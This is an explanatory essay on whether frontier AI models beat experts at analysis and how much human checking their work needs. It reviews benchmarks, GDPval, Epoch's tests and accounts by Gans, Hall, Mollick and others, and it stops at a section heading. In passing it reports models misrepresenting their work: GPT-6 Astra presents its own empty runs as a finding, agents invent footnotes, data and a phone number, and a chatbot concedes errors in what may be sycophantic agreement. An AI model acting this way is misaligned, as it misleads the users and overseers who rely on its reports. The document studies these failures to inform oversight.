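# Can frontier AI models outperform experts at complex analysis, and how much human oversight do they need?

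## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date. Professionals use them for analysis as well as for drafting and looking things up. For example, a lawyer or policy adviser gives a model conflicting material and gets back a recommendation with reasons. Some report that the result was better than an expert's, or came faster, often after several rounds of correction. Readers need to know exactly what these claims mean before judging whether they are true and how closely a person still has to check a model's analysis.

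In an invented case, an adviser to a regional health authority must recommend whether a small maternity unit should stay open. The evidence in her file conflicts. A study links units with few births to worse outcomes for newborns, ambulance records show that the next hospital is fifty minutes away, and a budget forecast includes savings that the unit's managers dispute. She gives the file to an AI model and asks for a two-page memo. The first draft relies almost entirely on the study, and she points out that the study covered only city hospitals. The second draft counts one saving twice. The third recommends a transfer arrangement that the ambulance service has already refused, which she knows because she was at the meeting. Once she has corrected that, she is happy with the memo and tells a colleague that the AI did in an afternoon what took a consultant three weeks last year, and did it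 better.

She claims that the memo is better than the consultant's (quality), that it took less time (speed) and that the model did the work (independence). Each claim can be true while the other two are false.

The claims about quality, speed and independence can each be true when the other two are false. The quality claim holds if outside readers compare the two memos without knowing who wrote which, and prefer hers. It would hold even if she had spent two weeks of evenings checking the drafts against the file, more hours than the consultant billed, and even if the readers liked the memo mainly for its realism about the ambulance service, which came from her. The speed claim would hold alone if she finished in an afternoon but missed a fourth error, and the memo's better passages were hers. It is less obvious that the independence claim can hold alone, but it would if she changed only the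 wording and the model did all the analysis. That analysis could still be mediocre, and if she reread every source to check it, it could take longer than one from a consultant who knew the region and could have written it in a morning.

Independence is also hard to measure. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI system build a simple breathing-exercise app and take it through Apple's review into the App Store. People intervened five times. The researchers attributed four interventions to Apple's rules or a software crash, and one to the system, which had lost track of login details they had given it. They call their treatment of the crash a judgement call. The adviser's corrections also need to be sorted by cause. The model could have found the limits of the study and the double-counted saving in the file. The ambulance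 service's refusal was not in the file, and a consultant who had missed the meeting would have made the same mistake.

### Models, prompts, sessions and agents

A model here is a very large neural network that a company has trained, mostly on text, to produce a fitting continuation of whatever text it receives. The prompt is the person's instruction plus any documents supplied with it. In a multi-turn session, the person and the model take turns replying to each other. At each turn the software normally gives the model the earlier exchange along with the new message, so a remark about city hospitals can still shape a draft two turns later. The network itself does not change during the session, so unless the software saves notes, the next session starts without any of the adviser's corrections.

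Steering means changing what the model does by telling it something after the first instruction, such as asking for a one-page version. Course correction is steering that identifies an error or a wrong direction and has the model fix it, as with the saving counted twice. It does not always work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho, a researcher there, describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from survey data he supplied. He gave it two rounds of feedback, around forty comments in all. The model added graphs and links that the first draft lacked, but it also introduced new problems, and Ho decided he would rather rewrite the piece from scratch.

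An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as search, code and files. The model writes a command, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, runs one such set-up for business analysis. The agent receives a task and a folder of source files on an isolated computer with no internet connection. It has up to 500 turns (steps by the agent, not messages from a person) to produce finished documents, and it can't ask anyone questions. For a more extreme case, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page describes a model that can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents.

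So "the AI did it" can refer to a single chat reply, the last of four drafts, or days of unattended work. The adviser's memo was the last of four drafts, and her three corrections contributed to it.

### What makes a task analytic

An analytic task requires reaching a reasoned judgement from incomplete or conflicting material. Examples include legal opinions, policy memos and most empirical research. The hard part is synthesis, which means combining conflicting considerations into one conclusion and justifying the weight given to each. The adviser's file has no figure for how many extra minutes in an ambulance a given improvement in newborn outcomes is worth, so two competent people could read it and disagree.

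Recall, by contrast, means producing a fact that a source already states, such as the year a statute took effect. The model either produces it or fails to. Asking what the law is on a point that two appeal courts have decided in opposite ways is a borderline case. Answering well requires judging which decision a higher court would follow, even though the question resembles recall.

In a calculation, a rule fixes the result once the inputs are known. Deciding whether a flood barrier built to last eighty years is worth its cost is only partly a calculation. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which future benefits count for less than present ones. A benefit of £1 million in year eighty is worth about £304,000 today at a rate of 1.5% and about £20,000 at 5%. Arithmetic can't determine which rate to use, and economists have argued over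 it for decades.

Other tasks have a checkable answer, meaning that somebody can verify the result without repeating the reasoning. A program passes or fails its tests, and a proof-checking program accepts or rejects a proof. Diagnosis from conflicting symptoms is a borderline case. The physician weighs evidence much as the adviser does, but a biopsy may show within days whether the diagnosis was right. Nobody can check the adviser's recommendation this way, because nobody will observe what would have happened if the authority had decided differently.

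These distinctions matter because models do not perform evenly across them. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, reviewed the record from 2023 to mid-2026 and found that models had overtaken experts quickly on bounded, well-specified tasks whose results someone can evaluate, but much less consistently on long projects and novel problems. Several of the scores they rely on are already old, but a newer test found a similar pattern. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models real tasks from their own institute and found them better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that calls for judgement. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures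 as a key finding about what the models could do. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have exposed the mistake, because finding it required someone to ask why the runs were empty.

### Kinds of evidence

The adviser gives her colleague an anecdotal report, which is an account of one or a few uses, chosen and judged by the person who tells it. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) gives a recent example, describing a video that Claude Fable 5.2 made from a single prompt with no feedback. Such a report can show that a model has at least once produced a result the teller considered good.

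An open-world evaluation, such as the App Store experiment, is a long, realistic task given to an agent once or a few times and examined in detail instead of being scored automatically. Kapoor and colleagues classify a test by five features, none of which is decisive alone: whether it takes place among live users and services, whether a person would need days or weeks for the task, whether there are few enough tasks to inspect closely, whether people may help with incidental obstacles, and whether the assessment rests on reading the agent's logs. The logs can contain details that aren't visible in the outcome. In the App Store experiment, they showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, and Apple approved the app anyway. An open-world evaluation can establish that an agent can do a task under favourable conditions, but not how often it would succeed.

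A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that every model attempts under the same conditions and that testers score by a set procedure. When a question has one right answer, testers compare the model's answer with it. Analytic work needs a different procedure. In AA-Briefcase, the business test with the sealed-off computer, Artificial Analysis checks each document against a list of pass-or-fail criteria. It also has AI judges compare two submissions and pick the one with the deeper and better-structured analysis. Both submissions come from AI models, so the score can rank models against one another, but it includes no expert baseline, meaning a measure of human performance to compare them with.

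A benchmark can show how models compare on its own tasks, under its own conditions. Kapoor and colleagues explain that its scores may overstate or understate how well models do ordinary work. Developers can train on any task precise enough to score automatically, and test questions leak into training data, so scores can be too high. They can also be too low when an agent that could have done the job gets stuck on a CAPTCHA or a usage limit.

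In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then compare the results. Because access doesn't depend on people's enthusiasm for the model, a trial can establish what difference access made for those people and those tasks. Trials take time to run and publish, which is a handicap when models change within months.

The distinction between open-world evaluations and benchmarks isn't always sharp. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, resembles an open-world evaluation when experienced professionals grade the work by hand. GDPval-AA, the version Kapoor and colleagues say people commonly cite, uses AI graders and is much closer to an ordinary benchmark. It therefore helps to check which version a "GDPval score" refers to.

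### Which models lead in December 2026

The two strongest generally available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks them first and second on a weighted average of nine benchmarks, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60 points) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (59). Fable 5.2 scores 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

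The ranking of models depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including finance, law and chip design, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first. On AA-Briefcase, which is closer to the adviser's problem than most benchmarks, Anthropic lists Opus 5.5 slightly ahead of Fable 5.2 in the overall rating, 1800 to 1785, although Fable 5.2 met more of the pass-or-fail criteria.

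The order also changes quickly. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top of one index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of its own index on October 27, Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra followed with 57. Within three weeks newer models had passed both, and the company's page *GPT-6 Astra* now describes that model as deprecated.

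Over a year, the differences are far larger than a few index points. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that an agent can complete to a standard a client would accept. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reports 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Margondai and colleagues discount developers' figures for their own products, but no plausible discount would close that gap. Epoch AI saw a similar change on a smaller scale. In Ho's test, published in February 2026, the first draft from Opus 4.5 had no graphs. By October, Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try.

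A complaint about a model from late 2025 may therefore describe a weakness that no longer exists, or one that remains. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch's tasks in November, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Praise can also go out of date. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor on a test of questions about software because, Artificial Analysis found, it was more likely to leave out key facts.

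A model's name and date do not fully identify what somebody used. The leading models run at several effort settings, and most published scores come from the highest. Also, when Anthropic's cybersecurity and biology safeguards flag a question, the company often routes it to a less capable model, so a biologist who reports on Fable 5.2 may have been reading answers from Opus 5.

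## What professionals have reported

Since early 2025, several professionals have published accounts like the adviser's, with enough detail to show which model they used, what they asked it to do, how much they helped it and who looked at the result. Most are impressed, though one calls his experiment a failure. The accounts differ most in how the work was checked. Some writers read the model's work and gave an opinion, one sent it to academic journals, and in one case a second researcher rebuilt the data by hand.

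### Judging a report by reading it

In February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, a product that searches the web, reads what it finds, searches again and writes a long report. It ran on a version of o3, a model OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. For Understanding AI's *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee asked a random sample of his newsletter's readers for difficult questions from their own fields. He sent each of 19 readers two unlabeled reports on their question, one from OpenAI's product and one from Google's equivalent.

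Sixteen of the 19 readers preferred OpenAI's report. Seven rated it at or near the level of an experienced professional in their field. A majority guessed that a person would need at least ten hours to produce something comparable, and four guessed a week. Nobody guessed a week for any of Google's reports, and two guessed half an hour.

Rick Wolnitzek, a retired architect, asked Deep Research for a building-code checklist for a 100,000-square-foot educational building. It hit a paywall at the International Code Council, so it looked for the same material elsewhere and found a summary of the standards on an Arkansas government site, a Nevada county's list of required plumbing fixtures, a California page about school toilets and a Washington city's notes on recent code changes. After consulting 21 sources over 28 minutes, it returned 15,000 words. Wolnitzek thought this was better than an intern's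 work and up to the standard of an experienced professional, who would have needed six to eight hours or more.

An antitrust lawyer compared the 8,000-word report she received favourably with the work of an entry-level attorney and estimated that a person would need 15 to 20 hours to produce it. She wanted to use the tool at work, especially if it could search the commercial databases that hold more obscure rulings. Chris May, a mechanical engineer, asked how to build a hydrogen electrolysis plant. He received 4,000 words in four minutes and estimated that an experienced professional would need a week to write something as good.

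These are informed opinions, but Lee's readers knew that a machine had written both reports, and they had no human report to compare them with. The hours are guesses about work that nobody did. Lee asked for a verdict, which readers could give without checking any sources. Leaving the sources unchecked could matter for Wolnitzek's checklist, because building codes differ between jurisdictions and the model had drawn on documents from four states. A design team would still have to work out which rules applied to its site. A few readers noticed that their reports left out recent events, such as Donald Trump's election, which the product could have found by searching.

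A lighter legal test shows how little a short task can reveal. In *Anthropic's 'Dangerous' Fable Is Back! How Does It Do?* (July 2026), the trade site Artificial Lawyer asked Claude Fable 5 for the world's most concise confidentiality agreement under English law, in no more than 150 words. The model wrote one of about 120 words, with an explanation that the promises were mutual so that each side gave the other something in return, as English law requires of an ordinary contract. The site also asked for opinions on law firms' AI strategies and disagreed with many of them. It saw no "huge difference" from earlier models on these tasks, but said it had not tried any really difficult technical problems. It asked its lawyer readers what they thought of the agreement.

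### What journal referees caught

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, used o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model from late 2024, to turn an idea he describes as fairly non-serious into a paper in less than an hour. *Economics Letters* published it. He then spent 2025 testing how far this would go, working through a long list of undeveloped ideas as fast as he could with whatever models were current. He skipped the usual seminars and conversations with colleagues. He released the papers he was satisfied with and sent them to journals, and he threw many others away.

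Gans produced many working papers during the year. Journals below the top of the field accepted a few, some better journals asked for revisions, and several top journals rejected his work. He concluded that the experiment, which he describes as high-speed research without much human input, "was a failure".

He had expected mathematical slips and checked the derivations carefully, but the referees found that some of his papers claimed equilibria he had not fully established. An equilibrium is roughly a set of strategies that no player would gain by abandoning alone, and a result in game theory depends on which definition of equilibrium applies and what each player knows at each point. He used to keep his models simple enough that he could move back and forth between the algebra and his intuition and notice when they did not match. Because the AI could handle more complicated mathematics, he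 attempted more general results and could no longer rely on this habit to catch errors. He repaired the papers after review.

Gans writes that more than one referee rarely noticed such a gap, but that one always did. But he can only count the gaps that somebody noticed. Suppose each of three referees independently has a one-in-five chance of seeing the problem. Two or more would see it only about 10% of the time, which fits his experience, and all three would miss it about half the time. The one-in-five figure is invented, but if referees seldom agree on an error, some errors have probably got past all of them.

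The referees also told him that some of his ideas weren't very interesting. He had written papers about waiting at the airport and leaving a theatre. Before AI, when a project became difficult, he had to ask whether it was worth finishing. AI removed the difficulty, so he stopped asking. He also padded his better papers with extra sections because they were now easy to write. He attributes his failure to notice these flaws partly to pride, since the problems were still reasonably hard and he was happy to have solved them.

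Gans also lost time to mistakes that never reached a referee. The models stated formal results with confidence, and he spent days believing he had a result when he did not. He had different models look for one another's mistakes and used Refine.ink, a tool for reviewing research papers, but found that this wasn't enough. The tools did help him understand a dense article in *Econometrica*. He then built several papers on it, which he still counts among his better ideas. For 2026 he planned to keep using AI first, but to wait at least a month before releasing anything and to get more feedback from colleagues.

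Gans thinks that human judgement about research will remain important even if the models improve greatly. His year with AI can't establish this, because developers have since replaced every model he used, and part of the failure came from his own rule that nobody else would see the drafts. He also has no comparable year without AI, so nobody can tell how many of the weaker ideas he would have pursued anyway.

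### A study rebuilt by hand

On January 3, 2026, Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, released a paper that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had produced in less than an hour. It updated a 2020 article, which Hall had co-written, on whether sending every voter a postal ballot helps either party. The paper got a much closer check within a week, when Graham Straus, a doctoral candidate at UCLA, did the same update independently of Hall and without AI. Straus and Hall (2026) reported his findings in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*

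Counties in California, Utah and Washington switched to universal postal voting in different years, so the original study compares the change in counties that had switched with the change over the same period in counties that had not. The agent had to reproduce the published estimates, collect election results and switching dates up to 2024, and rerun the analysis. Hall supervised it very little once it had started, but much of the planning was already in the prompt, which specified the data to load, eight earlier papers and particular follow-up analyses.

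The agent reproduced the original results exactly. For the update, it used adoption of California's Voter's Choice Act to date each county's switch to voting by post, and found the right starting election for 29 of the 30 counties that had adopted the law. It got Imperial County wrong, and so did Straus on his first attempt, because the state's website was unclear. Where both had collected results for the same race, their figures were almost identical. The agent's most important omission was some races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington in 2020 and 2024, which made little difference because every county in both states already voted by post.

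The agent estimated the main effect, on the Democratic share of the vote, at 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. Straus estimated it at 0.004. For turnout, the agent's basic estimate was 0.026 and Straus's was 0.023.

The work was much weaker where the agent went beyond the original design:

- Hall had asked for a comparison of the effect before and after 2018. The agent skipped it and went straight to comparing groups of counties by the year they switched.
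- It had the votes and population figures needed to calculate turnout for 2022 but never did so.
- For one robustness check, it left out the 2024 election when the prompt had suggested leaving out 2020.
- Its paper describes one analysis as covering only California counties that eventually adopted the act, while the code goes to some trouble to include counties that never did.

It also kept poor records of how it collected the data, which Straus and Hall attribute partly to a prompt that was not specific enough about record-keeping.

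Their list of the agent's errors omits a problem that may matter more than any of them. In 2020, California responded to the pandemic by guaranteeing every voter a postal ballot, and it later made the guarantee permanent. From then on, every county in the study had universal postal voting, whether or not it had adopted the earlier act, so no counties without it were left to compare against. The agent still dated the switch by the earlier act. When Straus used the date voters actually began to receive ballots, the main estimate rose to 0.009, which is still small but, unlike the agent's estimate, is statistically significant at the 10% level. Someone who checked only whether the agent had followed the original method would have missed this problem.

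Straus and Hall conclude that the agent did a remarkably good job on the update, with the kind of small mistakes a person would also make, but that its new analyses had significantly more severe errors. They add that such agents need expert oversight to produce accurate papers. This is the best-documented account here, but it covers one run on one article with public data and code, and the person who wrote the prompt had helped write the original article.

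### Would the user accept the work?

Anson Ho, whose forty comments on a draft article appear earlier, judged results by whether he would use them, a standard that is harder to define than Straus's comparison of numbers. His February 2026 account for Epoch AI covers three tasks from his job, which he chose because he expected them to be relatively hard for models. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, about as much effort as he would make in ordinary work.

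For the first task, Claude Code had to rebuild the website for an economic model with more than forty adjustable parameters. It could read the academic paper and see the existing site. It produced a working page with attractive graphs, which would have impressed someone who looked no further. But many of the page's predictions differed vastly from the real model's, and it lacked a feature for comparing scenarios.

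In the article task, the first draft from Claude Opus 4.5 left out some of the survey questions. It also suggested that forecasters had underestimated progress in cybersecurity because the subject had received less public attention, but Ho found nothing in the material to justify that explanation. The final task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter, which usually takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, moved the main text to the newsletter but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

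Ho then forecast when an AI would succeed at each task on its first try, allowing two rounds of comments for the article.

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the model's website | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The three forecasts imply that the chance of at least one success by the end of this year is somewhat below 23%. It would be about 23% if the forecasts were independent, but a better model would help with all three tasks. Ho finds writing an article easier than building the website, yet he gave the article the lowest odds, partly because developers can't easily measure good writing and so can't easily train models for it.

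Epoch has since run a larger version of the exercise twice. Mantell and Stewart describe the October run, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt with no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work.

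Despite the 65% score, Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if a person had submitted it. They say the models may have been meeting the easier criteria. In one design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic even though it had many examples of Epoch's style. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Newer models also fell short when Hong repeated the test in November.

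Neither test repeated Ho's three tasks exactly, so they can't show whether his forecasts were right. The October tasks included some similar to the website and the article, but without the two rounds of comments that Ho had allowed. A model that fails in one attempt might pass after forty comments. The later tests do show that nine months of rapid progress had automated one basic charting task at Epoch but had not produced a model the institute would accept as a colleague. Ho and his colleagues knew they were judging a machine doing their own jobs, which could have made them stricter than an outside client.

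### Nine and a half hours without supervision

The most enthusiastic account, which also describes the longest run, comes from Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School. He used Claude Fable 5 before its public release and thought it was a large step beyond every other public model he had tried. He published his impressions on June 9, 2026, in his newsletter, One Useful Thing.

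Mollick's biggest project came from his own research. Academics often have to sort messy answers, for example by rating how innovative an idea is. They usually have several people rate the same answers and check statistically whether the ratings agree. AI models might do this work, but comparing their ratings with people's has been difficult and expensive. Mollick asked Fable to solve the problem. It wrote a 19-page design document and then worked for nine and a half hours to build software it named Concord.

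Mollick found errors and omissions, some of which came from the design he had asked for, and had the model correct them. He spent an hour with the finished product and expected it to contain more bugs that he couldn't find quickly and that a software engineer would have to fix. He says researchers had needed such a program for years and nobody could have made money building it. If so, the realistic alternative to Concord was no program, so the lack of a comparison with human work matters less here. Researchers who rely on Concord's statistics would still want to know that they are right, and an hour is a short time to check.

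In another project, Mollick asked Fable for an interactive map of how far a person can travel from various cities in a given time. Fable started other AI agents to do the research and collected more than 2,200 specific flights, along with rail schedules and road speeds. Mollick noticed that remote places such as Greenland had only estimated times and told it to find real ones. Fable then had groups of agents test one another's findings and worked out details such as how often ships sail to Pitcairn Island in the Pacific. Mollick could see the Greenland estimates on the map, but he could not see hundreds of smaller choices or how the model had made them. He compares his role to that of a patron who commissions a work, pays for it and judges the result.

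Mollick's November account of Claude Fable 5.2, again based on early access, is the closest recent equivalent. He told the model to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives which parks and water projects local governments are planning. For a first issue, it read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. Mollick, who regularly evaluates business plans in his job, wrote that he would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced this one by the end of a semester. The model estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick stopped before launching, partly because he feared that the business would charge customers without giving them something good in return, so the plan was never tested with customers.

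Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, in a form that would be fun to use. The first version was a fifteen-week course website with tests, which was accurate but dull. When he complained, the model made a children's game with bells to ring. It also wrote confident explanations of why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered that didn't take into account what Auden had said about the poem. Each repair took minutes once Mollick pointed out the problem, but the model identified none of the problems on its own. He is unsure how much of this was due to the model and how much to his own instructions.

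### Using one model to check another

In several of these cases, people used a second model for part of the checking. While writing about his year, Gans gave ChatGPT 5.2 Pro a single prompt and got a complete econometrics paper in 19 minutes and 10 seconds. He had no idea whether it was nonsense. ChatGPT rated the paper not yet publishable. Google's Gemini rated it coherent and probably publishable once somebody had implemented the method, and Gans left it to others to judge the paper.

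In his June account, Mollick called a paper by Fable 5 the most sophisticated social science paper he had seen from an AI working from a single prompt and one piece of feedback. A reader reported in a comment under the One Useful Thing post that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had reviewed the paper and recommended major revision, mainly because its strongest claims were not the registered ones and several central concepts were fragile. The reader, who had not read the whole paper, called it solid and thought these were problems that authors normally fix during review.

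That verdict may be too generous. Researchers register their claims before seeing the results so that they can't search the data for a pattern and then present it as what they set out to find. If the strongest claims are unregistered, a reader needs to know how many other claims the model tried. Revision might fix that or leave the paper with little to report, and a person would have to read it closely to find out which.

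The most recent legal example is also the weakest as evidence. *ChatGPT: I failed to deliver reliable, comprehensive legal research* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), posted on November 13, describes an attempt to have ChatGPT-6 examine 56 amicus briefs (submissions from outsiders to a court case) in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. The account consists of an apology that ChatGPT wrote after Claude criticised its analysis. The apology covers incomplete analysis, questionable citations and errors that disproportionately favoured OpenAI, and it includes a warning that Claude's findings need independent checking too. Chatbots often agree with criticism whether or not it is sound, so the apology can't confirm the errors without a comparison of the analysis with the briefs.

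### The cases side by side

| Report | Model | Task | Human input | Result | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Understanding AI, Feb 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 19 questions from readers' own fields | One question each | 7 of 19 rated it at or near experienced professional level | The readers, by reading |
| Gans, 2025 | o1-pro and later models | A year of economics papers | Ideas, direction, checks of the mathematics | A few acceptances, none at top journals | Journal referees |
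| Straus and Hall, Jan 2026 | Claude Code | Reproduce and update a voting study | Detailed prompt, little afterwards | Update nearly right, new analyses weak | Straus, by redoing the update |
| Ho, Epoch AI, Feb 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT Atlas and others | Website, article, publishing | 30–60 minutes a task, about forty comments on the article | Nothing he would use | Ho |
| Mollick, One Useful Thing, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Research software, map, paper | Short prompts, a few corrections | Working software after nine and a half hours | Mollick, for an hour; ChatGPT for the paper, at a reader's request |
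| Artificial Lawyer, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Short contract, strategy questions | Single prompts | No huge difference from earlier models | The site's own reading |
| Hong and colleagues, Oct 2026 | Six models | 11 tasks from Epoch's work | None after the briefing | Best models met 65% of criteria | Epoch, by its standard for employees |
| Mollick, Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Business plan, literature course | One prompt for the plan, several corrections for the course | Plan worthy of a good student team; course accurate but at first dull | Mollick; other models for the course |
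| Hetzscholdt, Nov 2026 | ChatGPT-6 | Analysis of 56 court briefs | A demanding research assignment | Errors alleged, then conceded | Claude |

None of these reports shows a model beating an expert at the same analytic task. Only Straus and the Epoch researchers could compare the model's work with a person's, and they knew which was which. The other writers relied on their own sense of what an intern, a new attorney or a team of MBA students would have produced. All the writers, including Straus and the Epoch researchers, chose which attempts to write about.

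The models did best when someone had already decided what the work should look like. Claude Code could follow a published method almost perfectly but went wrong when it had to design its own analyses. Fable 5.2 got the facts of Auden's course right but needed Mollick to tell it that the website was boring. Gans, by contrast, chose the weak ideas himself, and the AI made it easy to finish them.

In most cases, finding the problem took knowledge the model hadn't used, but fixing it was often quick. Straus had to know that California had changed its voting law. Gans needed a referee who thought about what the players in his model could know. This kind of checking doesn't automatically increase with the amount of work a model can produce. Straus redid by hand what had taken Claude Code less than an hour, and Mollick had one hour to check the product of nine and a half hours of work.

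## What it means to outperform an expert

A claim that a model outperformed an expert is incomplete unless it specifies the expert, the tasks, the judge, and the time and tools each side had. In the adviser's case, the expert is one consultant who took three weeks, the task is a single memo, and the judge is the adviser, who helped write the memo she prefers. Several research groups have run controlled comparisons in which models and professionals do the same tasks and other people grade the work. The results vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85% of the tasks in one test and 6% in another.

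### Which expert, and under what conditions

Suppose a model's memo is better than 60% of the memos that qualified consultants would write. If the health authority hires one consultant at random, the model has a 60% chance of producing the better memo. If the authority hires five consultants who work separately and keeps their best memo, the model has to beat all five, and its chance falls to 0.6^5, or about 8%. So the model outperforms a typical consultant but usually loses to the best of five. The tests below generally use one professional per task, so they compare models with a typical member of whatever group the researchers recruited.

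Test conditions can favour either the model or the expert. A model without web access can't look up a statute, and a professional who earns a flat fee has little reason to spend a second day on a test question. The choice of tasks also matters, because similar models will look weak if researchers keep only the questions that an existing model gets wrong.

The result can also depend on who judges the work. Blinded grading, in which graders don't know whether a person or a model produced the work, stops an enthusiast from favouring the model on principle, but graders can still disagree about which piece of work is better.

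### Why a 60% win rate can mislead

Researchers often summarise blinded head-to-head comparisons as a win rate, the share in which graders prefer the model's work. Some add ties to the wins. Either way, a narrow loss counts the same as a disastrous one.

Suppose the health authority needs 100 memos a year and can get them all from either consultants or a model. The figures are invented.

| How the model's memo compares | Memos | Gain or loss on each | Total |
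|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 60 | +£1,000 | +£60,000 |
| Slightly worse | 36 | −£1,000 | −£36,000 |
| Seriously wrong, and the authority acts on it | 4 | −£50,000 | −£200,000 |

The model wins 60% of the comparisons but leaves the authority £176,000 worse off. The other 96 memos produce a net gain of £24,000, which has to cover four serious errors, so the model would be the better choice only if each error cost less than £6,000.

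This assumes that consultants never make serious errors. If they made four equally costly ones, all in memos where the model did better, the model would come out £20,000 ahead. The authority therefore needs to know how serious each side's errors are, as well as how often its memos are worse.

### GDPval and its 44 occupations

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, compared models from OpenAI and several competitors with professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, financial analysts and concierges. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mainly on a computer.

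The researchers recruited professionals with at least four years' experience (14 on average) and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each professional wrote tasks based on their own work. A task consisted of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Other professionals sent tasks back for revision, and each task received about five human reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take a professional seven hours on average. The headline results come from a subset of 220 tasks.

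The graders were other members of the same occupation, who read the request and the files, ranked unlabeled pieces of work and explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Two graders still agreed only 71% of the time.

In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. GPT-5 won 39.0% outright, and the older GPT-4o won 12.5%. By February 2026 the top score had risen to 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

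The newer percentages count ties as well as wins. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. The ordinary GPT-5.2, at a very high effort setting, had 50% wins and 21% ties, so the professional's work was at least as good as the model's half the time.

OpenAI did not say in its April announcement who had graded the work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives no wins-or-ties score for the company's next model and instead lists an Elo rating on GDPval-AA, the version with AI graders. Elo ratings rank competitors by their results against one another, and Brand and Burnham noted in February that GDPval-AA didn't include the professionals' work, so nobody can convert GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of 1,748 into a share of wins against people. Several models have come out since the April score, and the current leaders would probably do better.

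In their written explanations, graders most often attributed the 2025 losses of Claude, Gemini and Grok to not following instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised files they didn't deliver, or ignored data in the request. GPT-5 followed instructions better and lost mainly because of formatting. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other professionals to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. These professionals rated about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. They rated roughly another 26% unfit for use and about half usable but weaker than the human version. For the remaining 23%, they disagreed with the original verdict and preferred the model's work.

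If the same mix applied to GPT-5.5's losses, which make up about 15% of its comparisons, the model would produce unusable work on about 4% of tasks and catastrophic work on about one task in 220. That rate might be acceptable to a sales team but not to a hospital. This estimate is rough because a stronger model may fail in different ways. The researchers rated GPT-5's losing work but not the professionals', so nobody can do the health authority's calculation with real numbers.

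### Executive decisions and business cases

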